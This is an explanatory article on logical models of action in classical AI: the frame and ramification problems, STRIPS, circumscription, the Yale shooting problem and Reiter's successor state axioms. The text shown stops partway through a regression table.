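# Limiting unintended consequences in formal action models: how causal laws restrict what an action can bring about

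## What is a formal action model, and what is the frame problem?

A formal action model describes, in a logical language, how actions change some part of the world. It lists the facts that can vary, the available actions, the conditions each action needs and the changes each action makes. Given this description and a starting state, a program can infer what will be true after any sequence of actions, and a planning program can search for a sequence that achieves its user's goal. John McCarthy first discussed a program of this kind in 1959, and *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) gave the subject much of its vocabulary. The 1969 paper envisages a program that looks for a strategy it can prove will solve its problem, then carries the strategy out.

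A person who plans to telephone a friend assumes that the telephone will still be there after they look up the number in the phone book. A proof can't rely on unstated assumptions, so the model has to supply that fact, and every other equally obvious one, in some form. Much of the technical work on action models has gone into supplying such facts efficiently without introducing false ones.

### A lamp and two switches

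Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, works with a circuit small enough to describe completely: a battery, two switches and a lamp that is on exactly when both switches are closed. Three things about it can vary, and each is a fluent, a property of the world that actions can change. Call them sw1 (the first switch is closed), sw2 (the second switch is closed) and light (the lamp is on). A state is a full assignment of values to all the fluents at one moment. Three true-or-false fluents allow eight states on paper, but the wiring permits only four, one for each setting of the switches. A state constraint captures this. It is a formula that must be true in every possible state, here

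sw1 ∧ sw2 ≡ light

where ∧ means "and", and ≡ means that the two sides are true together or false together. The formula contains nothing about cause. It would be just as true of a device in which the lamp somehow drove the switches.

The circuit has two actions, toggle1 and toggle2, each of which flips one switch. Thielscher writes an action law as a triple ⟨C, a, E⟩, where a is the action, C the condition it starts from and E its effect. The law applies in a state S if everything in C is true in S. The new state is (S \ C) ∪ E, which replaces the items in C with those in E. Suppose the first switch is open, the second is closed and the lamp is off, written {¬sw1, sw2, ¬light}, where ¬ means "not". The law ⟨{¬sw1}, toggle1, {sw1}⟩ applies and yields {sw1, sw2, ¬light}. Closing the switch is the direct effect, a change stated in the description of the action itself. But the wiring rules out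 this new state, in which both switches are closed and the lamp is off. In the real circuit, the lamp also comes on. This is an indirect effect, or ramification, which is a change that follows from a direct effect through general laws about the domain. The wiring constraint alone, however, does not determine that the lamp must change rather than the second switch.

Either switch in this circuit can be flipped at any time, but most actions have preconditions, which must be true before the action can be carried out. Soutchanski's (2025) lecture slides, *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, give the example of a robot with blocks on a table. The robot can move a block to the table only if nothing is on top of the block and it is not already on the table.

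Tabulating what each action does in every state takes too many entries to be practical. Dupin de Saint-Cyr, Herzig and colleagues (2024) give the example of ten light bulbs in *Reasoning about Action and Change*. Ten bulbs have 1,024 joint states, and the table for a single switch would need an entry for each, even though the switch changes only one bulb. A usable notation therefore records only the changes. Thielscher's rule of deletion and insertion does so safely, because anything not in C stays in the set. An ordinary logical axiom that records only the changes does not guarantee that everything else stays the same.

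### What classical logic leaves open

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates the gap with two axioms. After Paint(x, c), object x has colour c, and after Move(x, p), object x is in position p. Suppose A is a red object in the house, and someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. The axioms entail that A is now in the garden, but not that it is still blue.

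The reason lies in what entailment means. In classical logic a conclusion follows from a set of axioms only if it is true in every interpretation that makes the axioms true. Just after the painting, A is blue in all of them. The axiom for moving then fixes the position of A and puts no limit on its colour, so among the interpretations there is one in which A turns green on its way through the door. Nobody who wrote those two axioms had that story in mind, but it violates neither. An interpretation of this sort, which satisfies the axioms but describes a course of events their author did not intend, is an anomalous model, and a single one is enough to block the proof. (The axioms leave the position of A open after the painting as well. That does no harm here, since the move puts A in the garden from wherever it was.)

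The obvious solution is to add the missing facts as frame axioms. A frame axiom is a formula which specifies that a given action leaves a given fluent unchanged. The example needs two of them, one for the fact that moving an object doesn't change its colour and one for the fact that painting an object doesn't change its position. With these added, we can derive that the object is blue and in the garden.

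McCarthy and Hayes had met the same gap in a plan for a telephone call, in which a person p looks up q's number and then dials it. Their premises put q at home and a telephone in p's possession in the starting situation. (They define a situation as the complete state of the universe at an instant, of which a model gives only some of the facts.) Their axiom for dialling requires both facts to hold when p dials, in the situation that results from looking up the number, but no premise guaranteed that they still would. To complete the proof, they rewrote the axiom for looking up numbers so that it also guaranteed that people stay where they are and keep their telephones. They called these additions "quite ad hoc". In a later section they named the general difficulty the frame problem, which is that with n actions and m fluents, one might have to write down mn conditions of this kind.

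The frame problem in its original form is that frame axioms work, but too many of them are needed. McCarthy and Hayes suggested some tentative solutions. One was to attach a number of fluents to a "frame" and describe an action by listing only the fluents it changes. The rest are presumed unchanged, just as assigning a value to one variable in a computer program leaves the other variables alone. This presumption is closely related to the closed-world assumption, the rule that what is not stated or derivable is false.

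### Writing down what stays the same, and computing it

Soutchanski puts the number of frame axioms at about 2 × A × F in the worst case, for A actions and F fluents. The factor of two, absent from the 1969 estimate, arises because each true-or-false fluent needs one axiom for staying true (an uncovered block is still uncovered after the robot moves it to the table) and another for staying false (a covered block stays covered when the robot moves a block that was resting on something else). A model with 10 actions and 20 fluents then needs about 400 frame axioms, and one with ten times as many of both needs about 40,000. The actual number is somewhat lower because actions do change some fluents, but each action usually changes very few. If each of the ten actions changes two fluents, the model's author would have thought only the twenty or so effect axioms worth writing.

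Frame axioms cause difficulties beyond their number. The author has to think of every one, and the program has to reason efficiently with them. An author who learns something new would also like to add an effect axiom without changing the rest of the model, but explicit frame axioms may need to be amended too. For example, a frame axiom might state that objects keep their colour when moved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the exception of an object moved into a pot of paint. If the author adds this effect but forgets to amend the frame axiom, the model implies that the object has two colours at once.

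Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the representational frame problem, which is how to state what persists, from the inferential frame problem, which is the work of drawing conclusions from that statement. On his account, the best-known solution in the situation calculus, the formalism that grew out of McCarthy and Hayes's paper, solves only the representational problem. One line of logic may be enough to state that everything persists unless something changes it. But to find the colour of A after fifty actions, a program may still have to carry the colour through fifty situations, one inference at a time. With twenty fluents, that makes a thousand inferences, nearly all of which show only that a fluent has not changed.

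Most symbolic AI programs avoid this work by using some variant of what Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy, which updates the entries in memory that an action changes and leaves the rest untouched. This strategy can miss an action's indirect effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a robot takes a teacup from a cupboard. If the robot updates only the position of the cup and the contents of the cupboard, its memory will contain the wrong position for any spoon that was resting in the cup.

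Philosophers also use "frame problem" for a wider question. Jerry Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs to re-evaluate after the robot acts. If there are too many beliefs to check them all, the program needs a way to tell which are relevant, and that depends on the task. A robot making tea needs to know that it can now fill the cup, while a robot cleaning the cupboard needs to know that the shelf is bare. Formal action models leave this problem unsolved, because whoever writes the model chooses the relevant fluents before the reasoning starts.

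### Indirect effects and things that go wrong

The ramification problem is the problem of deriving an action's indirect effects from general laws, so that the action's description need state only the direct ones. In 1988, Marianne Winslett called it the dual of the frame problem, because the frame problem concerns the facts that remain true when someone acts and the ramification problem concerns the facts that must change. An author could try to avoid it by writing the lamp into the laws for the switches, but Thielscher shows that the number of laws can then grow exponentially. If one switch belongs to n sub-circuits, each with another switch and its own lamp, a complete description of toggling it takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ laws, or 2,048 for ten sub-circuits, and one new constraint can force the author to rewrite the whole set. Indirect effects can also cause further effects. In another of Thielscher's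 examples, a switch turns off a light, someone in the darkened room walks into a chair, the chair falls into a television set, and the implosion sets off the fire alarm. The problem is hard because its solution must be compatible with a solution to the frame problem. Inertia, the default that a fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to change, must allow the lamp to change while keeping the second switch as it was.

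The qualification problem is the problem of listing every condition, or qualification, that can stop an agent from carrying out an action or stop the action from succeeding. McCarthy and Hayes listed seven for their telephone call, including that someone may have torn out the page or inked over the number, the caller may be blind, or the phone system may be out of order. An axiom can exclude any one of these, but it is always possible to think of another. The circuit example has the same problem, since the battery may be flat or the bulb burnt out. *On Action Theory Change* (Varzinczak 2014), whose running example is an agent that buys coffee from a machine, adds the case of an agent whose arm has rusted and stuck. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues doubt that the problem is peculiar to representing actions. In their view it arises in any kind of modelling, because a representation always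 abstracts from the physical situation. Soutchanski's slides take the practical approach of ignoring minor qualifications and treating the listed preconditions as complete, so every prediction assumes that none of the ignored qualifications arises.

### Two senses of "unintended consequence"

People who work with action models use "unintended consequence", or similar phrases, for two different things. One is an unintended prediction, where the axioms entail or allow something the modeller did not mean. Examples are the object that turns green on its way to the garden and the lamp that stays dark with both switches closed. The mistake is in the description, not in the world, and a better description removes it.

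The phrase can also mean an unwanted change, which the plan really causes but its user doesn't want. For example, someone closes the first switch to see whether it sticks, and the lamp comes on and wakes a sleeping child. Unwanted changes are one kind of side effect. A side effect is any change a plan makes that is not specified in its goal, whether or not the model predicts it. Many side effects are harmless, and some are welcome.

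A model can be free of unintended predictions and still lead to unwanted changes. A planner whose only goal is a closed first switch may correctly predict that the lamp will come on and choose the plan anyway, because its goal doesn't require the lamp to stay off. With a faulty model, the planner can't foresee the change. Varzinczak describes an agent who reasonably believes that buying a coffee never prevents others from using the machine. Then she watches the customer ahead of her buy one, and the machine goes out of order. Until then, she could not have planned around this effect, however much she cared about the people behind her in the queue.

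Causal laws help much more with unintended predictions than with unwanted changes. A causal law is a directed rule by which one condition brings about another, and it may not be applied in reverse. In Thielscher's rule for the circuit, closing the first switch causes the lamp to come on, provided that the second switch is closed. Since the rule runs from switch to lamp, it does not support the unintended prediction that the second switch opens, and inertia can keep that switch closed. The rule is only a partial remedy for the unwanted change. A planner equipped with it can predict that the lamp will come on before anyone touches the switch, but has a reason to prefer another plan only if someone has also specified that the lamp should stay off.

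## How can a model assume that nothing else changes?

Instead of using frame axioms, a model can build the assumption of no change into the program that computes the next state. STRIPS, a robot planner from the Stanford Research Institute, works this way. An earlier planner by Green found plans by proving theorems. It needed frame axioms, and after every move of the robot it might have to prove again that a box was still in its place. To avoid this, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, decided to name only the relations that an action affects and to assume that the rest remain valid.

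### Add lists and delete lists

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes each action by a precondition and two lists. The precondition is a formula that must follow from the program's description of the current state. The delete list holds the facts that might no longer be true after the action, and the add list holds the facts that the action makes true. In the paper's example, push(k, m, n), the robot pushes object k from place m to place n. ATR gives the robot's position, and AT gives an object's position.

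| push(k, m, n) | |
|---|---|
| Precondition | ATR(m) ∧ AT(k, m) |
| Delete list | ATR(m), AT(k, m) |
| Add list | ATR(n), AT(k, n) |

If we take a state s to be the set of simple facts that are true in it, the next state after an action a is

(s \ Del(a)) ∪ Add(a), provided that Pre(a) is true in s

where Pre(a), Del(a) and Add(a) are the precondition and the two lists. If Pre(a) is false in s, the robot cannot carry out the action there and the program has no next state to compute. Suppose the robot and box B are at b and box C is at c, so that s is {ATR(b), AT(B, b), AT(C, c)}. After push(B, b, a) the state is {AT(C, c), ATR(a), AT(B, a)}. Box C is still at c because nothing removed that fact from the set, and the program proved nothing to keep it there.

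Thielscher's action laws for the lamp circuit use the same deletion and insertion, except that the condition C in his laws also serves as the delete list. A condition that still holds after the action, such as the door being open when a robot drives through it, must therefore appear again in the effect E. In STRIPS, such a condition only has to be left off the delete list.

The rule rests on two closed-world assumptions. The first is that any simple fact missing from the set s is false, so an author can record where a box is without listing all the places where it is not. The second, which replaces the frame axioms, is that an action leaves unchanged every fluent that is not in its lists.

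The original program's world model was a set of logical formulas of any kind, and the program derived negative facts from general rules, such as the rule that an object in one place is not in another. Deleting a formula from such a model leaves open whether it is true, whereas deleting a fact from the set s makes it false.

The assumption that nothing else changes gives correct predictions only if the lists are complete. Suppose a third box, D, sits on top of B. After push(B, b, a), the computed state has B at a and D still at b, in mid-air. This is the same mistake the robot made with the spoon in the teacup. To model the lamp circuit correctly, the model's author has to write one version of the action for when the second switch is closed and another for when it is open.

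Fikes and Nilsson had dealt with milder cases of this. A robot that drives somewhere ends up facing a new direction, whatever direction it faced before, so they allowed a delete-list entry that removes every fact of the form FACING(x). They also considered inferred facts. The program may have concluded from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and it must drop that conclusion when either box moves. They therefore chose some predicates, including AT, as primitive, and had the program store every other fact together with the primitive facts it depends on. The lists then need to cover only the primitive facts. This removes outdated conclusions, but it does not update the position of box D, because that position is itself a primitive fact.

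### Stating the assumption in logic

Nilsson and Fikes called the part of STRIPS that computes the next state an "extra-logical mechanism". It runs forward from a known state. Inferring what happened earlier from how things ended requires inertia as a premise, written in the same language as the rest of the model. But inertia is a rule with an open-ended set of exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that classical logic cannot express such rules because adding a formula to a classical theory never removes a conclusion.

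Around 1980, several researchers devised logics for nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can invalidate an earlier conclusion. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott (1986) illustrate this with a student who usually meets his adviser on Thursdays. He concludes that they will meet next Thursday. When he learns that the adviser will be out of town all week, he withdraws that conclusion, even though his belief about typical Thursdays was correct.

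McCarthy's contribution was circumscription, a method that keeps only those models in which a chosen predicate is true of as few things as possible. ("Model" here has its logical sense, an interpretation that makes the axioms true.) If A(P) stands for the axioms, with P the predicate to minimise, circumscribing P amounts to adding a further axiom:

∀p [ (A(p) ∧ p ≤ P) → p = P ]

Here p ≤ P means that P is true of everything p is true of. The formula means that no predicate satisfying the axioms applies to only a proper subset of the things P applies to. A conclusion follows from the circumscribed theory if it is true in every minimal model. "Fewer" means a proper subset, not a lower count. A model in which P is true of only x is smaller than one in which P is true of x and y, but neither smaller nor larger than one in which P is true of only z.

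To apply this to the frame problem, McCarthy introduced a predicate for abnormality. Write Holds(f, s) for "fluent f is true in situation s", Result(a, s) for the situation that action a leads to from s, and Ab(f, a, s) for "f is abnormal with respect to a in s", meaning that something about doing a in s may stop f from being true. One axiom then covers persistence for every fluent and every action:

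Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, Result(a, s))

The modeler adds an axiom for each known effect and circumscribes Ab, with the values of Holds in later situations allowed to vary. They must vary because, if they were fixed, circumscription could not remove an abnormality from a model in which a fluent changes, since the change requires that abnormality.

The method rules out the model in which the object turns green on its way to the garden. Moving the object forces one abnormality, because the object is no longer in the house. A model in which its colour also changes has a second abnormality, so it is not minimal, and we can conclude that the object is still blue. McCarthy hoped to get all such conclusions for a world of blocks that someone can move and paint. But his theory had unintended minimal models, as Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*. Hanks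 and McDermott demonstrated the fault with a much simpler example.

### The Yale shooting problem

A person is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots the person. (Later retellings call the victim Fred, and some make him a turkey.) The waiting stands for a period in which nothing of interest happens. Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, describe the story with four axioms:

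1. Holds(alive, S₀)
2. Holds(loaded, Result(load, s)), for every situation s
3. Holds(loaded, s) → Ab(alive, shoot, s) ∧ Holds(dead, Result(shoot, s)), for every situation s
4. the persistence axiom above

S₁ is the situation after loading, S₂ after waiting and S₃ after shooting. The axioms don't connect waiting with any change, so one would expect the gun to be loaded in S₂ and the victim to be dead in S₃. But circumscribing Ab leaves two minimal models.

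| | Intended model | Anomalous model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead, gun loaded | alive |
| Abnormality | Ab(alive, shoot, S₂) | Ab(loaded, wait, S₁) |

In the intended model, the gun stays loaded after the shot because there is no axiom that shooting uses up the bullet. In the anomalous model, the gun becomes unloaded during the wait without any cause, and the victim survives.

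Both models are minimal. If the gun is loaded in S₂, axiom 3 requires Ab(alive, shoot, S₂). If it is not, then it was loaded in S₁ but no longer is, and axiom 4 requires Ab(loaded, wait, S₁). Every model therefore contains at least one of these two abnormalities, and each model in the table contains exactly one. Neither set of abnormalities is part of the other, so neither model is smaller. Since the victim is dead in one and alive in the other, we can derive only the trivial conclusion that he is alive or dead in S₃.

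Hanks and McDermott also show how a reasoner could arrive at each model. One reasoner starts at S₀ and assumes at each step that things are normal unless the axioms forbid it. The victim then survives the loading, the gun stays loaded through the waiting, and only the shot brings about an abnormality. Another reasoner works backwards, first assuming that being shot at in S₂ is normal with respect to staying alive. By the contrapositive of axiom 3, the gun was not loaded in S₂. But it was loaded in S₁, so waiting must have been abnormal. Both reasoners make every assumption of normality they can, and differ only in the order in which they make them.

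A nonmonotonic theory often has several minimal models, and that need not be a fault. Hanks and McDermott give the example of Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. If Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, Nixon is a pacifist in one model but not in the other, and a sensible reasoner should leave the matter open. Two different rules conflict in that example. The shooting story has only one default, that things are normal, and its applications at different moments conflict with each other, even though the right answer is not in doubt.

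Hanks and McDermott obtained the same pair of outcomes without circumscription, using Raymond Reiter's default logic and the nonmonotonic logic that McDermott had helped invent. They obtained it again after replacing the situation calculus with a different formalism for time. Their paper won an award at its conference, and a revised version appeared as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). By 1989, there were so many responses that Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, found it hard to imagine what another could add.

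### Preferring later changes

In the intended model the abnormality occurs at the shot, while in the anomalous model it occurs earlier, during the wait. An obvious repair is chronological minimisation, which prefers models where abnormalities occur as late as possible. Yoav Shoham proposed a version of this, which *Computing with Causal Theories* (Tin, 1990) traces to his 1986 doctoral thesis. Shoham minimised what is known about each situation, whereas circumscription minimises what is true in it. He showed that theories of a certain restricted form have a unique chronologically minimal model. Lifschitz instead developed a form of circumscription that minimises a predicate one point at a time, in an order specified by whoever writes the theory.

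In *The Logic of Persistence*, Kautz defines the preference directly as an ordering of models. He numbers the moments of time and calls a fluent f "clipped" at time t if it stops being true then. Let Clip₁ and Clip₂ be the sets of clippings (t, f) in models M₁ and M₂. M₁ is at least as good as M₂ if, for every clipping in Clip₁, either Clip₂ also contains it or Clip₂ contains an earlier clipping that Clip₁ lacks.

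In Kautz's version of the story, a gun aimed at John is loaded at time 1 and goes off at time 3, and firing also empties it. The intended model has two clippings, both at time 4, when John dies and the gun becomes unloaded. The anomalous model has only one, when the gun becomes unloaded at time 2 or 3. This clipping does not occur in the intended model and is earlier than both of the clippings that do, so the intended model is strictly better, and Kautz can prove that John is not alive at time 4. Counting changes would not help, because the anomalous model has fewer.

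Kautz himself raised the best-known objection to this method. In his example, he leaves his car in the parking lot in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it is gone. A preference for late changes implies that the car was there until the last possible moment before he found out, but a thief could just as well have taken it five minutes after he parked. Ordinary minimisation has trouble with the gun example but handles this one correctly. It yields one minimal model for each time at which the car might have disappeared, so it leaves the time open.

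Preferring late changes also has smaller problems. If the axioms say only that a fluent will change at some time, without setting a latest time, every model can be improved by postponing the change, so no minimal model exists. Hanks and McDermott add that if several years had passed between the wait and the shot, one might reasonably suppose that the gun was no longer loaded. They also object to solutions of this sort more generally, because the logician first decides which models are right, on grounds unrelated to circumscription, and then looks for an axiom that selects them. The preference for late changes is then the real theory of reasoning, and the circumscription axiom is one of what they call "hopefully harmless decorations".

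Kautz thought that the purely temporal solution often works because the order of time usually matches the order of causation. The loaded gun can cause the death, and it comes first. With the stolen car, we observe only an effect, and we can infer very little about when its cause occurred from when we discovered it. He concluded that a proper treatment of persistence would need a richer theory of causation.

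### Minimising causes

Lifschitz (1987), in *Formal Theories of Action (Preliminary Report)*, wrote axioms that explicitly describe the causal connections between actions and changes. This let him apply simple forms of circumscription to both the shooting problem and a world of blocks that can be moved and painted. Haugh made a related proposal in the same year. The approach is called causal minimisation.

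In outline, it replaces the abnormality predicate with one such as Causes(a, f, v), which means that action a, when it succeeds, gives fluent f the value v. The shooting story needs two such statements:

- Causes(load, loaded, true)
- Causes(shoot, alive, false)

The gun must be loaded for the shot to succeed. Under a general axiom, a fluent keeps its value unless a successful action causes it to take another. Circumscribing the predicate Causes limits actions to the effects the axioms require.

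In the intended model, Causes is true of only the two listed cases. For the gun to become unloaded during the wait, as it does in the anomalous model, Causes(wait, loaded, false) must also be true. Causes(shoot, alive, false) still holds in the anomalous model, even though no one dies, because it is an axiom about what shooting does and is true whether or not any shot succeeds. The anomalous model therefore has both causes from the intended model plus a third, so circumscription rules it out regardless of the order of events in time.

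The drawback is that the modeller must again state every effect as the effect of some action, much as in STRIPS. Suppose a model of the lamp circuit states that toggling the first switch causes sw1 to change, and includes the wiring constraint. When the second switch is closed and the lamp is off, closing the first switch must change something else too, but the axioms give no cause for that change. Minimisation must therefore leave one extra cause, and a cause that turns on the lamp and one that opens the second switch are equally minimal.

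### Keeping the facts fixed and varying the results

Andrew Baker found a way to keep minimising abnormality without getting the anomalous model. He and Ginsberg had argued that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. Baker (1991), in *Nonmonotonic reasoning in the framework of situation calculus*, develops the method in full. McCarthy's approach takes S₂, the result of waiting, as given and varies what is true in it. Baker instead holds fixed what is true in each situation and varies the function Result, leaving open which situation waiting leads to.

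Suppose there is a situation for every combination of fluents. In the anomalous model, Result maps waiting in a situation where the victim is alive and the gun is loaded to one where he is alive and the gun is not loaded. We can change Result so that waiting leads to a situation where he is alive and the gun is still loaded, which removes Ab(loaded, wait, S₁). Under McCarthy's approach, this change would add a new abnormality at the shot. Here it adds none, because Axiom 3 applies to every situation with a loaded gun, including those that nobody in the story ever reaches, so shooting in the new situation was already abnormal. The altered model therefore has strictly fewer abnormalities, and the anomalous one is not minimal.

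This works only if the catalogue contains the situations that the argument needs, so Baker adds an axiom about which situations exist. Without it, a model could have no situation in which the victim is alive while the gun is loaded. Loading the gun would then have to kill him, and since the facts are fixed, no change to Result could prevent it. An author who uses this method must therefore make a claim about every possible combination of fluents in order to predict the outcome of one story.

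The method also doesn't determine which indirect effects an action has. In the lamp circuit, closing the first switch can still either turn the lamp on or open the second switch. Neither outcome's set of abnormalities includes the other's, so minimizing abnormalities rules out neither. Any method that relies on minimal change under state constraints has this problem.

### Why causes are the thing to minimise

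The original method failed because one change can take the place of another. In the anomalous model, the gun becomes unloaded and nobody dies, and set inclusion cannot rank the unloading against the death. Causal laws rule out this substitution. The law that shooting a loaded gun kills is true even in a story where everyone survives, so a model is no better for having events that keep the law from applying. Baker's method works for much the same reason. Once all the situations are included, the abnormality of being shot with a loaded gun no longer depends on what happened in the story, and it acts like a general statement about what shooting does.

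Reiter's default logic offers another way to the same result. In 1980 he proposed a "frame default": if a fluent is true before an action, and can consistently be supposed true afterwards, conclude that it is. In his history of the idea, Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott never tested this rule. Their version for default logic kept the predicate Ab and used a default to minimise it. Researchers still came to distrust the frame default, and its reputation recovered only after they noticed that rules in logic programming languages such as Prolog behave like Reiter's defaults.

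Logic programs also led people to write effects such as "if the gun is loaded, shooting kills" as rules of inference, which, like causal laws, run in one direction only. If the law is an ordinary implication, the frame default is no better than Ab in the shooting story, because one can assume that the victim stays alive, then infer backwards that the gun was not loaded. A one-way rule blocks the backward step. Nothing else implies that the gun became unloaded, so by default it stays loaded and the shot kills the victim. By 2001, a program that checked whether the space shuttle could still manoeuvre after several faults used a version of the frame default.

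Other formalisms apply the same lesson. In the situation calculus, successor state axioms list everything that can change a given fluent. The event calculus minimises event occurrences separately from event effects, which also works for the stolen car. If theft is a possible event and the car's disappearance is its effect, a single theft at any time since the morning explains the empty space. Each possible time gives a different model, and none of these models is smaller than another, so the theory implies that someone took the car but not when.

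## How does the situation calculus list the causes of change?

A successor state axiom lists everything that can make one fluent true or false, and implies that any other action leaves the fluent unchanged. Raymond Reiter proposed these axioms in *The frame problem in the situation calculus* (1991). Inertia follows from them in classical logic, so they do not need circumscription or defaults, but the modeller has to vouch that each list is complete.

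### Situations as histories

McCarthy and Hayes took a situation to be the complete state of the universe at an instant. Reiter, answering Sandewall's *Position Statement for NRAC Panel on Ontologies for Actions and Change* (1997), instead defined a situation as a finite sequence of actions: "It's not a state, it's not a snapshot, it's a history."

In Reiter's notation, S₀ is the initial situation, in which nobody has done anything yet, and do(a, s) is the history s with the action a added at the end. The function do replaces Result. Fluents now take the situation as an argument, so that loaded(s) replaces Holds(loaded, s). The shooting story becomes a single term, which reads from the inside out:

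do(shoot, do(wait, do(load, S₀)))

If someone flips a switch twice, the circuit returns to its original state, but do(toggle1, do(toggle1, S₀)) and S₀ are different situations. Situations therefore form a tree in which every action starts a new branch and branches never rejoin. A plan is a term in the language, so a program can reason about it and compare it with other plans that nobody has carried out.

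Some branches of the tree describe histories that could never happen. The predicate Poss(a, s) picks out the actions that an agent can carry out in s, and each action has one axiom that gives its preconditions. Varzinczak (2006), in *What Is a Good Domain Description?*, uses the shooting story to separate the preconditions of an action from the conditions of its effects. Having a gun is a precondition of shooting, which gives

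Poss(shoot, s) ↔ hasgun(s)

A person can pull the trigger of an empty gun. Whether the gun is loaded determines only whether the victim dies, so it belongs in the description of the effect. The symbol ↔ ("if and only if") makes the listed preconditions complete, which means ignoring the minor qualifications.

The last component is a set of unique-names axioms. They state that actions with different names are different actions, and that move(x, y) and move(x′, y′) are the same action only if x = x′ and y = y′. Classical logic doesn't assume this, so without these axioms "wait" could be a second name for "unload", and waiting would empty the gun before the shot. *Situation Calculus by Term Rewriting* (2020) notes that Reiter's method needs a theory of equality between actions.

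### Explaining change instead of listing what persists

Reiter built on axioms that Andrew Haas proposed in 1987 about which actions could have produced a given change. *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (Schubert, 1990) illustrates the idea with a robot that holds an object. If the robot holds the object before an action and no longer holds it afterwards, the action must have been putting the object down or dropping it. Walking across the room is neither of those actions, so the robot still holds the object after walking. This single axiom replaces the frame axioms for walking, painting and every other action that doesn't affect the robot's grip.

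Schubert called these formulas explanation closure axioms because they close the list of possible explanations for a change. He thought they were useful even apart from the frame problem. People who notice wet grass can name the likely causes almost at once (rain, a sprinkler, dew, melted snow), and a program that understands stories needs to do the same.

Edwin Pednault contributed to the other half of the method, which describes effects. His language *ADL* (1989), which lies between STRIPS and the situation calculus, gives the exact conditions under which an action makes a fluent true. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) credits Reiter with combining the ideas of all three.

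### Deriving a successor state axiom

Consider a gun that someone can load, unload or shoot, and suppose that shooting empties it. The modeller writes three effect axioms, which apply in every situation s:

loaded(do(load, s))

¬loaded(do(unload, s))

¬loaded(do(shoot, s))

The first is a positive effect axiom, since it specifies when the fluent becomes true. The others are negative. With a variable a that ranges over all actions, the positive effects fit into one formula and the negative effects into another:

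a = load → loaded(do(a, s))

(a = unload ∨ a = shoot) → ¬loaded(do(a, s))

The content is still the same, and nothing yet follows about waiting. For a fluent F in general, let γ⁺(a, s) be the condition under which doing a in s makes F true, and γ⁻(a, s) the condition under which it makes F false. The effect axioms then have the form

γ⁺(a, s) → F(do(a, s))

γ⁻(a, s) → ¬F(do(a, s))

Reiter now adds the causal completeness assumption, which is that these two conditions cover every way in which F can change. In logic it becomes a pair of explanation closure axioms:

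¬F(s) ∧ F(do(a, s)) → γ⁺(a, s)

F(s) ∧ ¬F(do(a, s)) → γ⁻(a, s)

F changes from false to true only if something on the positive list happens, and from true to false only if something on the negative list happens. The second condition is equivalent to F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s) → F(do(a, s)), which is a single frame axiom covering all actions.

Together, the four formulas yield the successor state axiom:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

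A fluent is true after an action if and only if the action makes it true, or it was already true and the action does not make it false. The positive effect axiom and the frame axiom show that the right side implies the left. For the other direction, suppose F is true after a. The negative effect axiom then implies that γ⁻(a, s) is false. If F was already true, the second alternative holds; otherwise, the first closure axiom gives γ⁺(a, s).

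The modeller must also make sure that γ⁺ and γ⁻ are never true together. If they were, the original effect axioms would contradict each other, but the combined axiom would make F true, so the mistake would be hidden.

For the gun, the result is

loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload ∧ a ≠ shoot)

The same procedure works for fluents with more than two values. If painting is the only action that changes an object's colour, the axiom is that an object has colour c after an action if and only if the action paints it c, or it already had colour c and the action does not paint it a different colour. Moving an object is not painting it, so an object painted blue stays blue when it is moved to the garden. For the same reason, its colour does not change when someone opens a door or, in an example from Soutchanski, when a country elects a new prime minister.

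Since the derivation is mechanical, a program can repeat it whenever the modeller adds an effect. If the modeller remembers that an object can also change colour by landing in a pot of paint, they write one more effect axiom, and the program derives the axiom for colour again. Schubert (1994), in *Explanation Closure, Action Closure, and the Sandewall Test Suite*, thought this should ease the common worry that closure axioms need rewriting each time the model grows.

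### How many axioms are left

Soutchanski counts one successor state axiom for each fluent and one precondition axiom for each action. A model with 10 actions and 20 fluents therefore needs 30 axioms instead of about 400 frame axioms, and one with 100 actions and 200 fluents needs 300 instead of about 40,000. Soutchanski leaves out the unique-names axioms, whose number grows with the square of the number of actions. A hundred actions require 4,950 of these, one inequality for each pair, but a program can generate them all from the list of names.

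The length of each axiom matters as well as the number of axioms. The axioms stay short because the variable a covers all the irrelevant actions without naming them, and because few actions usually affect any given fluent. Schubert argued similarly in 1990 that adding explanation closure roughly amounts to changing "if" to "if and only if" in the effect axioms, so the total length stays of the same order. He called this an intuitive and empirical argument, since it depends on how people naturally write effect axioms. *A Hierarchical Situation Calculus* notes that when many actions influence a fluent, its axiom can become very complicated, but that this seems unavoidable in any approach.

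### Proving that the turkey dies

The shooting story needs one more successor state axiom. No action brings the turkey back to life, so γ⁺ for alive is always false. A shot kills it if the gun is loaded:

alive(do(a, s)) ↔ alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))

To find out what is true at the end of the story, a program can use regression, which replaces a question about a later situation with an equivalent question about an earlier one. The program replaces each occurrence of F(do(a, s)) with the right side of F's axiom, which mentions no situation other than s. Each substitution removes one action, and the program continues until only S₀ remains. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting, we can ask whether the turkey is alive in S₃.

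| Formula | Equivalent formula one action earlier |
|---|---|
| alive(S₃) | alive(S₂) ∧ ¬loaded(S₂) |
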